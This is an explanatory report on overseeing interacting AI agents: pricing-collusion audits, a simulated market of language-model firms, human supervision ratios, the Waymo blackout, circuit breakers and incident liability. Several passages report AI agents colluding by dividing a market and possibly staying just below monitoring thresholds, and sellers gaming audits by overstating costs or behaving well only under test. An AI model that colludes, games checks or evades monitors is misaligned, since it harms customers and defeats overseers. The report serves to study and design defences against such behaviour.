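Reading the code of a pricing program is expensive and can expose trade secrets. If the program is a neural network, the code also reveals little about how it behaves. Testing the program on artificial inputs is better, but nobody can test every market condition. A seller could also design a program that behaves well only during tests, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions.

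An auditor can instead use data from the real market. They can check whether margins rose when the last local rival adopted software, as they did in Germany, or ask a willing seller to cut its price briefly and record how rivals respond. A rival that matches the cut might just be competing. If prices then rise together, the auditor has a stronger reason to investigate, though den Boer and colleagues' objection still applies.

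Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose a more formal test that needs records from only one seller. It measures regret, which is how much more the seller could have earned by charging different prices while its rivals' prices stayed as they were:

regret = the largest average of [profit at the replacement price − profit at the actual price]

The auditor looks for the price-replacement rule, such as "whenever you charged 1.93, charge 1.66", that would have earned the shop the most on average over all the recorded rounds. If both invented shops always charge 1.93, this rule would earn shop A 412 per round instead of 338, so shop A's regret is 74 per round. If both charge 1.47, neither could earn more by changing its price, so the regret is zero.

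The rule needs to be able to replace each price separately. Hartline and colleagues give an example in which one seller can recognise customers with little to spend. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. Charging everyone a single price would not earn it more, so a weaker test that considers only single prices would pass it. But replacing 0.66 with 0.60 and leaving 0.30 alone would earn more, which shows that the seller is holding back from competing for the richer customers.

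### The data an audit needs, and what a pass means

For each round, the seller has to log the price it charged, the amount it sold, and the probability that its program would choose each possible price. The probabilities let the auditor estimate sales at prices the seller rarely used. If shop A charges 1.66 in a randomly chosen 2 per cent of rounds, each of those rounds counts as 50 rounds in the estimate.

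The first version of the audit required the seller to have some chance of using every price in every round, which few businesses would accept. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops that requirement. For a price the seller would never have used, the auditor assumes the sales figure consistent with the data that makes the seller look worst. A seller that never varies its price could therefore fail even if the price is competitive.

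The auditor also needs a range for the seller's costs and uses the cost within it that gives the lowest regret. The easiest way for a seller to cheat is therefore to overstate its costs. If shop A's cost were 1.53 instead of 1.00, 1.93 would be its best response to a rival charging 1.93, and its regret would be zero. An auditor who accepts any cost up to 1.60 would pass both shops at the collusive price. Hartline and colleagues found the same problem with simulated Q-learning sellers, which failed the test when the cost range was narrow and accurate but passed when it extended far above the true cost. The auditor should get invoices or industry figures before running the test.

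A pass means that, over the recorded period, the seller's prices were close to its best response to the market, for some cost the auditor considers possible. It doesn't show how the same program will behave next year or against a different rival. The test can also pass a seller that ignores information pointing to a lower price. A fail doesn't prove collusion, because a badly designed program also earns less than it could. Hartline and colleagues think a regulator could reasonably ban both collusive and badly designed programs, since good programs that pass already exist.

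The audit rests on a contestable idea of competition. A shop owner who keeps the price at 1.93 because a cut would start a price war is making a sensible business decision, but the audit ignores how rivals would respond and so counts the decision as regret. Stephen Breyer, then a US appeals judge, asked in 1988 how a court could order a firm to set prices without regard to its competitors' likely reactions. The audit gives one possible answer for firms that use software, because a program can log the data and the owner can replace the program if it fails.

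### Written bans and enforced rules

A regulator or marketplace could also try to prevent collusion as it happens. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of doing this in a simulated market. Two language-model firms chose how much to produce of each of two goods, and more output lowered prices. Collusion here meant dividing the market, with each firm specialising in a different good.

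One group of firms had no rules. A second had a written ban on collusion in its instructions. In a third, separate software watched the firms' output for signs of market division and imposed warnings, fines and suspensions according to published rules. The fines took 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, and firms could earn relief by returning to competitive behaviour. Each group had 90 runs, covering three models paired with themselves and three mixed pairs. The collusion score runs from 0 to 4.

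| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made little difference overall, though with GPT-5 Mini the average score rose from 2.93 to 3.60. The enforced rules lowered the score for every pairing. Without rules, mixed pairs colluded about as much as pairs of the same model, which is evidence against relying on differences between models to prevent collusion.

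The experiment's weakness is that the enforcement software and the collusion score both relied largely on how concentrated each good's production was and how far each firm specialised. The firms may have learned to stay below the thresholds that triggered fines without competing much harder. The fall in profit doesn't rule this out, because the fines caused some of it. A better test would report the prices customers paid, or use a measure of collusion that the enforcement software didn't monitor.

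The experiment also had only two firms, and the researchers chose the penalties after trial runs in the same kind of market. The software intervened in 81 of the 90 runs, so the rules worked mostly by punishing the firms rather than deterring them from the start.

According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, to deter collusion, the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size must be at least as large as the gain from colluding. In the invented price game, each shop earns 115 more per round by colluding than by competing. If an enforcer catches one case in four, the penalty must be at least 460 for each round of collusion. That is more than a shop's entire profit for the round, so a fine capped at that profit would be too small.

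Someone also needs the authority to impose the fines. An online marketplace could write such rules into its sellers' contracts, but nobody could do so under open governance.

### Competition law and the missing agreement

Competition law generally prohibits agreements between competitors, but two programs can learn separately to keep prices high without any agreement. In 1993, the US Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". Courts can infer a conspiracy from circumstantial evidence, but they look for more than similar prices.

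Coordination is easier to challenge when competitors share software. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that its software let landlords share confidential data and align their rents. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' non-public data to set current rents, and could train its models on such data only if it was at least 12 months old. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled against hotel customers in Las Vegas, holding that competing hotels did not restrain trade merely by each licensing the same pricing software.

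California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price or commercial term. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an anticompetitive agreement, and coercing someone to adopt a price it recommends, but doesn't ban these algorithms outright. It also makes cases under the state's competition law easier to start, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

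AB 325 is close to what Dorner (2021) recommended in *Algorithmic collusion*. Dorner thought it was probably too early to change the law for self-learning programs, but that pricing systems shared by competitors might already justify new rules. AB 325 does not change the law for programs that learn independently. It is less clear how it applies if two shops separately ask the same general-purpose language model to set their prices using each other's public prices. The model might count as a common pricing algorithm, but a violation would still require an agreement or coercion.

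EU law prohibits "concerted practices" as well as agreements, so it can reach looser forms of cooperation. In the 2016 *Eturas* case, a shared booking system had sent travel agencies a message announcing a limit on discounts. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that an agency that knew of the message and didn't object could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a firm is responsible for the algorithms it uses, as it is for its employees. But the law still allows companies to adapt to what they see their competitors doing, which is what an independent learner does.

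| Situation | US federal law | California | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms agree on prices and use software to enforce them | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Competitors use one supplier's program and pool their data | Unlawful if there is an agreement | Unlawful with an agreement or coercion, and easier to bring to court | Can be a concerted practice |
| Each firm's own program learns to keep prices high | Generally lawful | Generally lawful | Generally lawful |

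Some authorities can act without proving that anyone broke the law. Since 2023, Germany's competition authority has been able to impose remedies if a sector inquiry finds a significant and lasting disruption of competition, and Britain's has similar powers after a market investigation. These powers suit cases in the last row of the table better than a search for an agreement that may not exist. An approver at a company should record how the company chose its pricing software, what data the software receives and who else uses it, because those facts determine which row applies.

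### What carries over to the home agents

The agents on the invented street respond to prices but do not set them, so they have no price to collude on. The regret audit would miss the overload, because it detects agents that hold back from pursuing their own interests. The street overloads because each of the 200 agents fully pursues its own interest by choosing its cheapest hour, so all of them would pass with no regret.

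Collusion becomes possible once the agents sell something. Suppose the network operator holds auctions to pay suppliers for delaying heating, and needs to cut a planned load of 400 kW to 250 kW. If two suppliers have 100 homes each, either could provide the whole 150 kW reduction, so competition should keep the payment low. But two learning programs that bid against each other every cold evening could learn to bid high, as the simulated shops did. The closest evidence that this could happen with energy comes from Abada and Lambin's battery traders.

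High payments could also arise without coordination. If one supplier has 150 homes and the other 50, the smaller can offer at most 100 kW, so the operator has to buy the rest from the larger at almost any price. Eschenbaum and Greber (2026) model a related problem among homes with solar panels and batteries that trade on a shared platform. Since the price falls as homes export more, owners who take this into account sell less and use their batteries less than they otherwise would. The operator should check for such market power before suspecting the programs of collusion.

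A regret audit could work in the auction, because the suppliers could log their bids, the amounts they sold and the probabilities of other bids. But the main drawback of delaying heating is household discomfort, which the supplier's own agents estimate. A supplier could pass the audit by overstating that discomfort. The auditor should compare the estimates with the temperatures the households have confirmed and how often they override a delay.

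The results on timing and enforcement are also useful for the street. Random delays, which the British charger rules already use to spread out load, could also make it harder for sellers to coordinate. A written instruction to "avoid overloading the line" is unlikely to be enough, so the operator should set a limit on the load itself and penalize breaches. The operator can measure that load directly, so it would not have to fine anyone based on a proxy, which was the problem in the market-division experiment.

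Competing suppliers that coordinate to protect a shared power line could also use the arrangement to exchange commercial information. To reduce this risk, each supplier should send its planned load only to the network operator, which can publish the total or allocate capacity without revealing any supplier's bids, tariffs or customers to its rivals.

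## Supervising many agents and stopping them safely

A penalty for overloading the line arrives after the clinic has lost power, so somebody also has to be able to step in while the agents are running. For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act makes this a legal duty. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively in use. Those people must be able to:

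- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting, but it doesn't say how many systems one person may oversee or how fast that person must respond. The invented home agents are probably not high-risk, but the list makes sense for them too.

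The stop button is poorly suited to separately owned agents. If two suppliers' fleets are separate systems, each fleet can have a working button while nobody has one that stops both fleets on a street they share.

Automation bias is also hard to prevent with warnings. Someone who has approved 99 sensible heating plans has little reason to read the hundredth closely. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes providers and deployers as having asymmetric responsibility for this bias. The provider has to make it possible for people to be aware of the bias, but the deployer decides how many agents each person watches, which probably matters more.

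### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers estimate this number with a measure called fan-out. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to set it going again. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, introduced both neglect time and fan-out as measures, and Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, defined an equation for the number of robots one person can operate. In its usual form it is:

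fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The division gives the number of other robots a person can attend to before the first one needs help again, and the 1 stands for that first robot.

Suppose each home agent on the invented street can run for 58 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention. One person can supervise 58/2 + 1 = 30 agents, so 200 agents need seven people. Keeping seven people on duty day and night takes 1,176 hours of work a week, or about 30 full-time jobs for one street, which is more than any supplier would pay for.

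Even seven people are enough only if the agents need help at different times. If requests arrive at random, a standard queueing model gives an average wait of about two minutes. But if the price feed fails and all 200 agents send a request at once, the seven people need 29 rounds to answer them, and the last four requests wait 56 minutes. Answering all 200 within ten minutes would take 40 people, who would be busy for only a sixth of an ordinary hour.

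Researchers have since refined the estimate. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, used robots' tolerance of neglect to predict how well mixed teams would perform, and Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, report a more accurate model than the usual ones. A better estimate for ordinary conditions would still not help the street when the price feed fails, but letting one person answer 200 identical requests with a single decision would.

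### When the traffic lights went out in San Francisco

Driverless taxis are the best real-world test of this kind of supervision. When one of Waymo's cars meets something it can't resolve, it sends a request to a remote assistant, who gives advice that the car's software can accept or reject. The assistants don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

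That is about 43 cars per assistant. If every car were on the road at once, each could get an average of 1.4 minutes of an assistant's time per hour. Outsiders can't check whether this is enough. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies answered questions from Senator Markey, and none disclosed how often its assistants step in.

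On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and that a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog. Some cars waited in the road for a reply, which added to the traffic jams.

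Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was new. They cause only a short delay for one car at a broken light, but in a blacked-out district they made hundreds of cars depend on the same few people at once. The connection was probably not the bottleneck, since Waymo reports a median one-way delay of a quarter of a second or less.

The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more by Waymo cars. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and were on hold for 53 minutes during one call. The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, reports that just over 800 of the cars entered the affected area, so some stopped more than once. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled cars, but seems to have counted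 stops as cars.

SFCTA also reports that, as a result, people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

Waymo delayed suspending its service because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. It then told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves to avoid adding to the congestion. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

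Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* notes that some of the stopped cars were blocking others. Clearing the jam means moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company handles each car's request separately. Smith also speculates that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could have caused longer delays than the staff shortage alone.

Waymo's main technical remedy was to give its cars more information about power cuts, so they can cross dark junctions with fewer requests for help. This is cheaper than keeping a large reserve of assistants and should work for the next power cut, but it may not help with an event the cars haven't been prepared for.

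### A good crash record and a freeway ban

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, three cars had entered a construction closure on US Route 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV called this an "imminent hazard to public safety".

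Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that the company started freeway rides in California in November 2025, paused them in May 2026 after similar incidents, recalled about 3,800 cars in June and resumed the rides in July. After the November ban, it also paused freeway rides in other states. The DMV will lift the ban when Waymo shows that its corrections work.

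The Voice of San Francisco reports that, at a March 2026 city hearing on the power cut, Waymo said its cars in San Francisco had 88 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers. Both episodes are compatible with that figure, because a stationary car that blocks an ambulance hasn't crashed, and Waymo says the incidents on Route 101 involved no collisions or injuries. Crash rates mostly measure how well each car drives in ordinary conditions, so an approver also needs evidence about what the whole fleet does when many cars meet the same problem.

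The ban was also partial, leaving Waymo free to keep serving city streets. Until April 2026, the California DMV's only formal penalties were to suspend or revoke a company's permit. When cars from another company, Cruise, repeatedly blocked streets in August 2023, the DMV had to negotiate a voluntary 50 per cent cut in its fleet. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced powers to restrict a fleet's size, location and speed, or the weather in which it may run. An authority is more likely to act early if it can impose a milder measure than a total shutdown.

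### What California requires of a fleet operator

The April 2026 rules also set duties for the companies:

- **Safety case.** According to the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, this must describe what triggers remote assistance, how quickly staff respond, and the average and maximum delays in the connection.
- **Remote staff.** Assistants need training and a driving licence, and must be able to immobilise a car. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the staffing rules to commercial fleets as well as test fleets.
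- **Emergency calls.** Someone who knows the car's situation must answer emergency officials within 30 seconds.
- **Clearing an area.** When emergency officials close an area to driverless cars, the company has two minutes to order its fleet to leave or avoid it.
- **Reports.** Companies must report cars that get stuck in traffic lanes, and whether several of their cars got stuck at the same time.
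- **Changes.** Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that seven kinds of change require a modified permit, with more test miles and an updated safety case.

The 30-second limit covers calls from emergency officials, not requests from the cars. A company could meet it by moving assistants to the phones while hundreds of cars wait for advice. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, asked the DMV during the drafting to require monthly figures on how often companies meet the limit. A monthly average could still hide an evening of slow answers, so the reviewer should ask for figures from the worst hour too.

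The two-minute limit applies to sending the order, not to getting the cars out. If several hundred cars receive it together, they could jam the streets around the closed area. The company should rehearse clearing the area with its own fleet and with any other companies operating there, because all their cars will be leaving by the same few roads.

### How financial markets divide the job

Financial regulators have dealt with interacting programs for longer. They require each trading firm to control its own programs, and each trading venue, such as a stock exchange, to be able to slow or stop trading for everyone.

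In the EU, Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires a trading firm to test a trading program away from the live market before using it or substantially updating it. The firm must first release the program with limits on, for example, the number and value of its orders. Automatic checks must block orders that are too large or too far from the market price, and staff must monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. The firm must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every venue.

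Trading venues must have circuit breakers, which halt or limit trading when prices move sharply. In the United States, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 share index stops trading in all shares for 15 minutes, a 13 per cent fall stops it again, and a 20 per cent fall closes the market for the day.

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 shows why firms' own limits are not enough. A fund manager used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth $4.1 billion, at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the fund manager's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the fast programs traded more than 27,000 contracts with one another but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The Dow Jones share index was down about 9 per cent at its lowest point.

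An automatic circuit breaker then paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Prices steadied and began to recover. US investigators treated the fund manager's program as the main trigger, though prosecutors later charged a trader in London whose fake orders had added to the selling pressure. The selling program followed its owner's instructions, so a check for malfunctions would have found nothing wrong.

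The losses at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, show why venues' controls are not enough either. In late July 2012, the firm installed new software on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still contained old code, which the new settings accidentally switched on when trading opened on 1 August. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight made four million trades in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. Staff tried to fix the fault by removing the new software from the seven updated servers, but this switched on the old code there too. Knight needed a way to stop trading before looking for the cause.

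Programs that keep learning are harder to supervise at both levels. The EU regulation does not specify when continued learning counts as a substantial update that needs new tests. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading programs could learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. It also worried that many firms using similar models could react to a shock in the same way. In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised regulators for waiting to see what happened and called for stress tests designed around AI.

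A circuit breaker can also change behaviour before it operates. In January 2016, China introduced one that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7 per cent fall. It did so on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator then suspended it, partly because traders had rushed to sell before the halt. Home agents could learn something similar. If a stop usually follows a high load, and an agent's reward counts comfort but not the load, the agent gets more reward by heating early. When 200 agents learn this, their early heating raises the load and triggers the stop.

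### Who can stop the home agents

On the invented street, the supplier resembles the trading firm and the network operator resembles the exchange. An exchange can halt all trading because every order passes through its computers, but the operator can only pull the line's fuse, which would also cut power to the clinic. The street therefore needs a circuit breaker that stops only the heaters.

The table gives one possible design. The homes are in four groups of 50, as in the fallback schedule the supplier has already prepared.

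| Problem | Who or what triggers the stop | Homes affected | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A home is uncomfortable | Anyone living there | That home | Its ordinary thermostat |
| A supplier finds a faulty update | A named person on duty at the supplier | That supplier's homes | The fixed schedule, one group at a time |
| The load reaches 225 kW | The operator's meter, or its control room | Every home on the line | Two groups heat while two wait, changing over each hour |
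| A heater loses contact with the operator | The heater's own controller | That home | The same hourly changeover, using the heater's clock |

The meter has to trigger the third stop automatically, because cold weather affects many streets at once and the people in the control room would face the same kind of queue as Waymo's assistants. A person can then decide how long the stop lasts. Stopping should be easy, but restarting should require approval from one named person at the operator.

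Each heater should have a fixed controller that receives the stop signal and can overrule the agent, so that the supplier does not rely on the learned policy to obey. The controller should also check that the signal came from the operator, since anyone who could forge it could turn off the heating in 100 homes.

### Reaching every supplier's heaters

A supplier can't stop its rival's heaters, and a stop signal sent through each supplier's servers won't reach every heater if one of those servers is down. The network operator should therefore send the signal directly to the heaters, in one format that every heater must accept to be connected to the line.

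A stop message can also get lost when the internet fails, so the operator could regularly send each heater a permission that lasts five minutes. The heater follows its agent as long as the permissions keep arriving, and moves to the hourly changeover if they stop for any reason. An internet failure would then move all 200 homes to the changeover together, which is safe because only 100 of them heat at once and the line carries 200 kW.

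Some homes may still be out of reach. If x homes ignore the signal and all keep heating, and half of the others heat as planned, the number of heaters running is:

x + (200 − x)/2 = 100 + x/2

The line can supply 125 heaters, so the stop works with up to 50 homes out of reach. With 60, the load is 260 kW and the line overloads. Homes the operator exempts, such as those where someone would be in danger without constant heating, count towards the 50. The operator should check the total whenever a household changes supplier and test the signal on a mild night to find heaters that don't respond.

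Germany already has a system like this for larger devices. Since January 2024, network operators there have been able to reduce the power of newly installed heat pumps and car chargers when the local grid is close to overloading, regardless of who supplies the household. Operators must leave at least 4.2 kW available, and households pay lower network charges in return. The rules cover only devices above 4.2 kW, so the hypothetical heaters would be exempt, even though 200 of them can overload a line.

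### Why switching everything off can do harm

On the overloaded night, all 200 agents start heating at 1 a.m. and the load jumps to 400 kW. With the design in the table, the operator's meter triggers the stop and two groups switch off, cutting the load to 200 kW. At 2 a.m. the groups swap. By 3 a.m. every home has had about an hour of heating, no more than an hour later than planned.

If the operator had switched off all 200 heaters instead, every home would still have needed its hour of heat. When the operator allowed the heaters to run again, all the agents would have turned them on together again and put 400 kW back on the line.

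A total stop can even create an overload on a street that was working properly. Suppose the four groups are due to heat in turn at 1, 2, 3 and 4 a.m., each drawing 100 kW. A false alarm stops everything from 1 to 3 a.m. The first two groups miss their turns and start at 3 a.m. along with the third, so 150 heaters draw 300 kW. The operator can avoid this by restarting two groups at 3 a.m. and the other two at 4 a.m. The load then stays at 200 kW, and all four groups finish by 5 a.m., as planned. If the homes have cooled so much that they need more than an hour of heating, the changeovers have to continue for longer.

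If a supplier switched off a million such heaters while they were all running, demand would fall by 2 GW within seconds, about the output of two large nuclear reactors. Grid operators have to keep supply and demand in balance, so a sudden drop of that size could cause trouble far from any overloaded street. A supplier withdrawing a faulty update should therefore stop the heaters in batches over several minutes. The breaker on a single overloaded line can act at once, because 200 kW is too little to disturb the national grid.

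The safe state also depends on what the agents control. For a driverless car, California's rules define a "minimal risk condition" as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. A car stopped in front of a fire engine could satisfy that definition, and Smith has argued for a stricter minimum standard. On the motorway, blanking every speed sign would remove the warnings for drivers approaching a queue. A better fallback is to keep the existing limits in place until a simpler program with fixed rules takes over. Nashville kept such a program running in the background.

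The meters and logs should keep running during a stop, because the operator needs them to decide when to restart and the developer needs them to find the fault. The developer should also mark the nights with stops in the training data, so that the agents don't learn to heat early whenever the load begins to rise. The hourly changeover already weakens the incentive to heat early, because a home that waits still gets its heat.

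## Investigating incidents and deciding who answers for them

An investigation also starts with the meters and logs that keep running during a stop. Suppose three companies now supply the invented street: A has 100 homes, and B and C have 50 each. On a cold night, before the network operator has installed its circuit breaker, all 200 agents start heating at 1 a.m. A's homes draw a total of 200 kW, B's 100 kW and C's 100 kW, so the line carries 150 kW more than its limit and fails. The clinic loses power, and a patient is injured, which leads to €90,000 in damages.

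### Records that three companies can combine

Each supplier holds part of the evidence, and the network operator holds the rest. An investigator needs the same records from all of them:

| Record | What it can establish on the street |
|---|---|
| Agent identity and owner | Which supplier ran each heater that night, even if the household switched that week |
| Versions of the policy and guard, and learned values | Whether these were the agents that passed the joint test |
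| Observations | Whether every agent received the same prices, or one fleet had a faulty feed |
| Chosen and executed actions | Whether the heaters did what the agents decided |
| Messages, including stop signals | Whether anyone sent a warning, and who received it |
| Guard interventions | What the policy would have done without the guard |
| Load on the line | Whether the suppliers' logs add up to what the meter measured |

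If a policy chooses partly at random, the log also needs the random numbers it used. Without them, nobody can replay the night exactly.

Different owners' clocks have to agree. Suppose the agents have voltage sensors and should avoid a busy line. A's log shows its heaters starting at 1:00:00, and B's log shows its own starting at 1:00:40, so B's agents seem to have ignored a voltage reading that warned them the line was busy. But if B's clock is a minute fast, B's heaters started 20 seconds before A's, and A's agents ignored the warning. Since 2018, EU rules have required high-frequency traders to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of universal time, but accuracy to within a second would be enough for heaters.

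In finance, nobody had planned for a joint investigation before the 2010 flash crash, and US investigators took nearly five months to publish their reconstruction of it. The Securities and Exchange Commission then ordered the exchanges to build a shared audit trail that tracks each order across venues.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep the logs for at least six months. That is too short for a lawsuit, because an injured person can have three years to bring a claim. Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides* summarises guidance from Spain's AI agency, which also wants providers to log performance indicators and run automated alerts. Indicators help an operator notice trouble, but an investigator needs records of the individual decisions behind them.

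Heating logs reveal a lot about a household, so suppliers shouldn't have to hand them all over every night. Each supplier could keep its own logs and send the operator a cryptographic fingerprint of them. The fingerprint would reveal almost nothing about the homes, but it would no longer match the logs if anyone edited them later.

### What each supplier contributed

Under the usual legal test of causation, a defendant caused the harm if it would not have happened without them. Without A, the line would have carried 200 kW and survived. Without either B or C alone, it would have carried 300 kW and still failed. Only A therefore counts as a cause. If 200 different companies had each supplied one home, none would count as a cause, because removing any single home would not have prevented the failure.

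Measuring the excess load instead of the failure doesn't fix this. Removing A would cut the excess by 150 kW, and removing B alone or C alone would cut it by 100 kW. These reductions add up to 350 kW, but the excess was only 150 kW.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, always adds up to the right total. It imagines the suppliers joining the line one at a time and records how much each adds to the excess. It then averages over every possible order:

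share of supplier i = average of (excess after i joins − excess before i joins)

| Order of joining | A adds (kW) | B adds (kW) | C adds (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| B, A, C | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| B, C, A | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **66.7** | **41.7** | **41.7** |

Dividing the 150 kW in proportion to load would give 75, 37.5 and 37.5 instead. Supplier A does better under the Shapley value because a large supplier that joins early uses much of the line's free capacity. On average, A gets 133.3 of the 250 kW, compared with 125 kW under the proportional rule.

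Three suppliers can be arranged in only six orders, but 200 separately owned agents can be arranged in about 10³⁷⁵, so an investigator would have to average over a random sample. The arithmetic is also easy here because the total load is the sum of the individual loads. If the agents had reacted to one another, the investigator would need to replay the night in a simulator with some of them missing, and any gap between the simulator and the real system would cause errors in what someone is billed.

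### Why the method is a policy decision

The same logs support very different bills. The table divides the €90,000 under six rules.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to load | €45,000 | €22,500 | €22,500 |
| Shapley value of the excess load | €40,000 | €25,000 | €25,000 |
| Shapley value of the line failing at all | €60,000 | €15,000 | €15,000 |
| Only suppliers without whom the line would have survived | €90,000 | €0 | €0 |
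| Latest arrivals pay, if A came first and C last | €0 | €30,000 | €60,000 |
| Load above an equal quota of 83.3 kW each | €70,000 | €10,000 | €10,000 |

Better logging can't settle which rule is right. The third row arguably fits the injury best, since the patient was harmed by the line failure rather than by any particular number of kilowatts. The last row makes sense if the suppliers had agreed to equal quotas. Otherwise it would be unfair to A's customers, because A serves twice as many homes as either rival.

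Using the Shapley value of the excess still requires deciding who counts as a participant. If the participants are the 200 homes, each home's share is 0.75 kW and A's homes together get 75 kW, the same as under a proportional split. If the participants are the companies, a merger between B and C lowers their combined share from 83.3 to 75 kW and raises A's by the same amount. Companies could therefore reduce their bills by changing their corporate structure.

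The investigator also has to decide what "without A" means. In the table of orders, an absent supplier's homes don't heat at all. If they instead follow a fallback schedule spread over four hours, the shares become 75, 37.5 and 37.5.

For the street, the proportional rule seems the best default. It is easy to check, mergers don't affect it, and it treats every home alike. If the operator has given each supplier a limit, breaches of that limit should come first. Either way, the suppliers should agree on the rule before an incident, because afterwards each will favour the rule under which it pays least. None of these figures measures fault, since a supplier can contribute to an overload while obeying every rule it was given.

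### A theorem that says nobody can answer for some harms

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that above a certain level of autonomy, no division of responsibility among individuals is legitimate. They model people and AI agents as a network in which one member's output can influence another's actions. A legitimate division has to meet four conditions:

- Only members whose actions affect the chance of an outcome bear any responsibility for it.
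- Nobody's share exceeds the probability with which they could have predicted the outcome, given their own action.
- At least one member's share reaches some minimum.
- The shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies to feedback loops that include at least one person and one AI agent. It scores each agent on how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and on how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and their product is the agent's compound autonomy. Let Λ be the lowest compound autonomy among agents in such loops, and n the number of members in the smallest loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that for some outcomes, no member of the loop can predict the result with a probability above 1 − Λ. The shares then add up to at most n(1 − Λ), but they have to add up to 1. This is impossible if

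Λ > 1 − 1/n

A household and its home agent form a loop of two, because the agent learns from overrides and the household reacts to the temperature. If the agent scored 0.9 and 0.6, Λ would be 0.54, which is above the threshold of 0.5. The two shares could then total at most 2 × 0.46 = 0.92, leaving at least 8 per cent of the responsibility unassigned.

The proof also assumes that each agent's behaviour is a mixture of a human-aligned policy and an autonomous one, that the network doesn't change, and that feedback settles into a single stable pattern. Tibebu and Shemtaga show that the first assumption can hold approximately. More importantly, the proof requires that nobody outside the loop can influence the harm.

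Real institutions don't meet these conditions, mainly because of the limit on foresight. Suppose a careless driver takes a 1-in-100 risk of hitting someone and does hit them. Under the second condition, the driver could bear at most 1 per cent of the responsibility and nobody would bear the other 99 per cent, even though no AI or feedback loop is involved. Courts avoid this result by asking whether the risk was foreseeable. If it was, the driver can owe the full damages. Strict liability often doesn't require foresight at all.

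The driver also undermines the claim that a legitimate division always exists below the threshold. To prove it, Tibebu and Shemtaga assume that the members' predicted probabilities add up to at least 1, which is false for rare harms.

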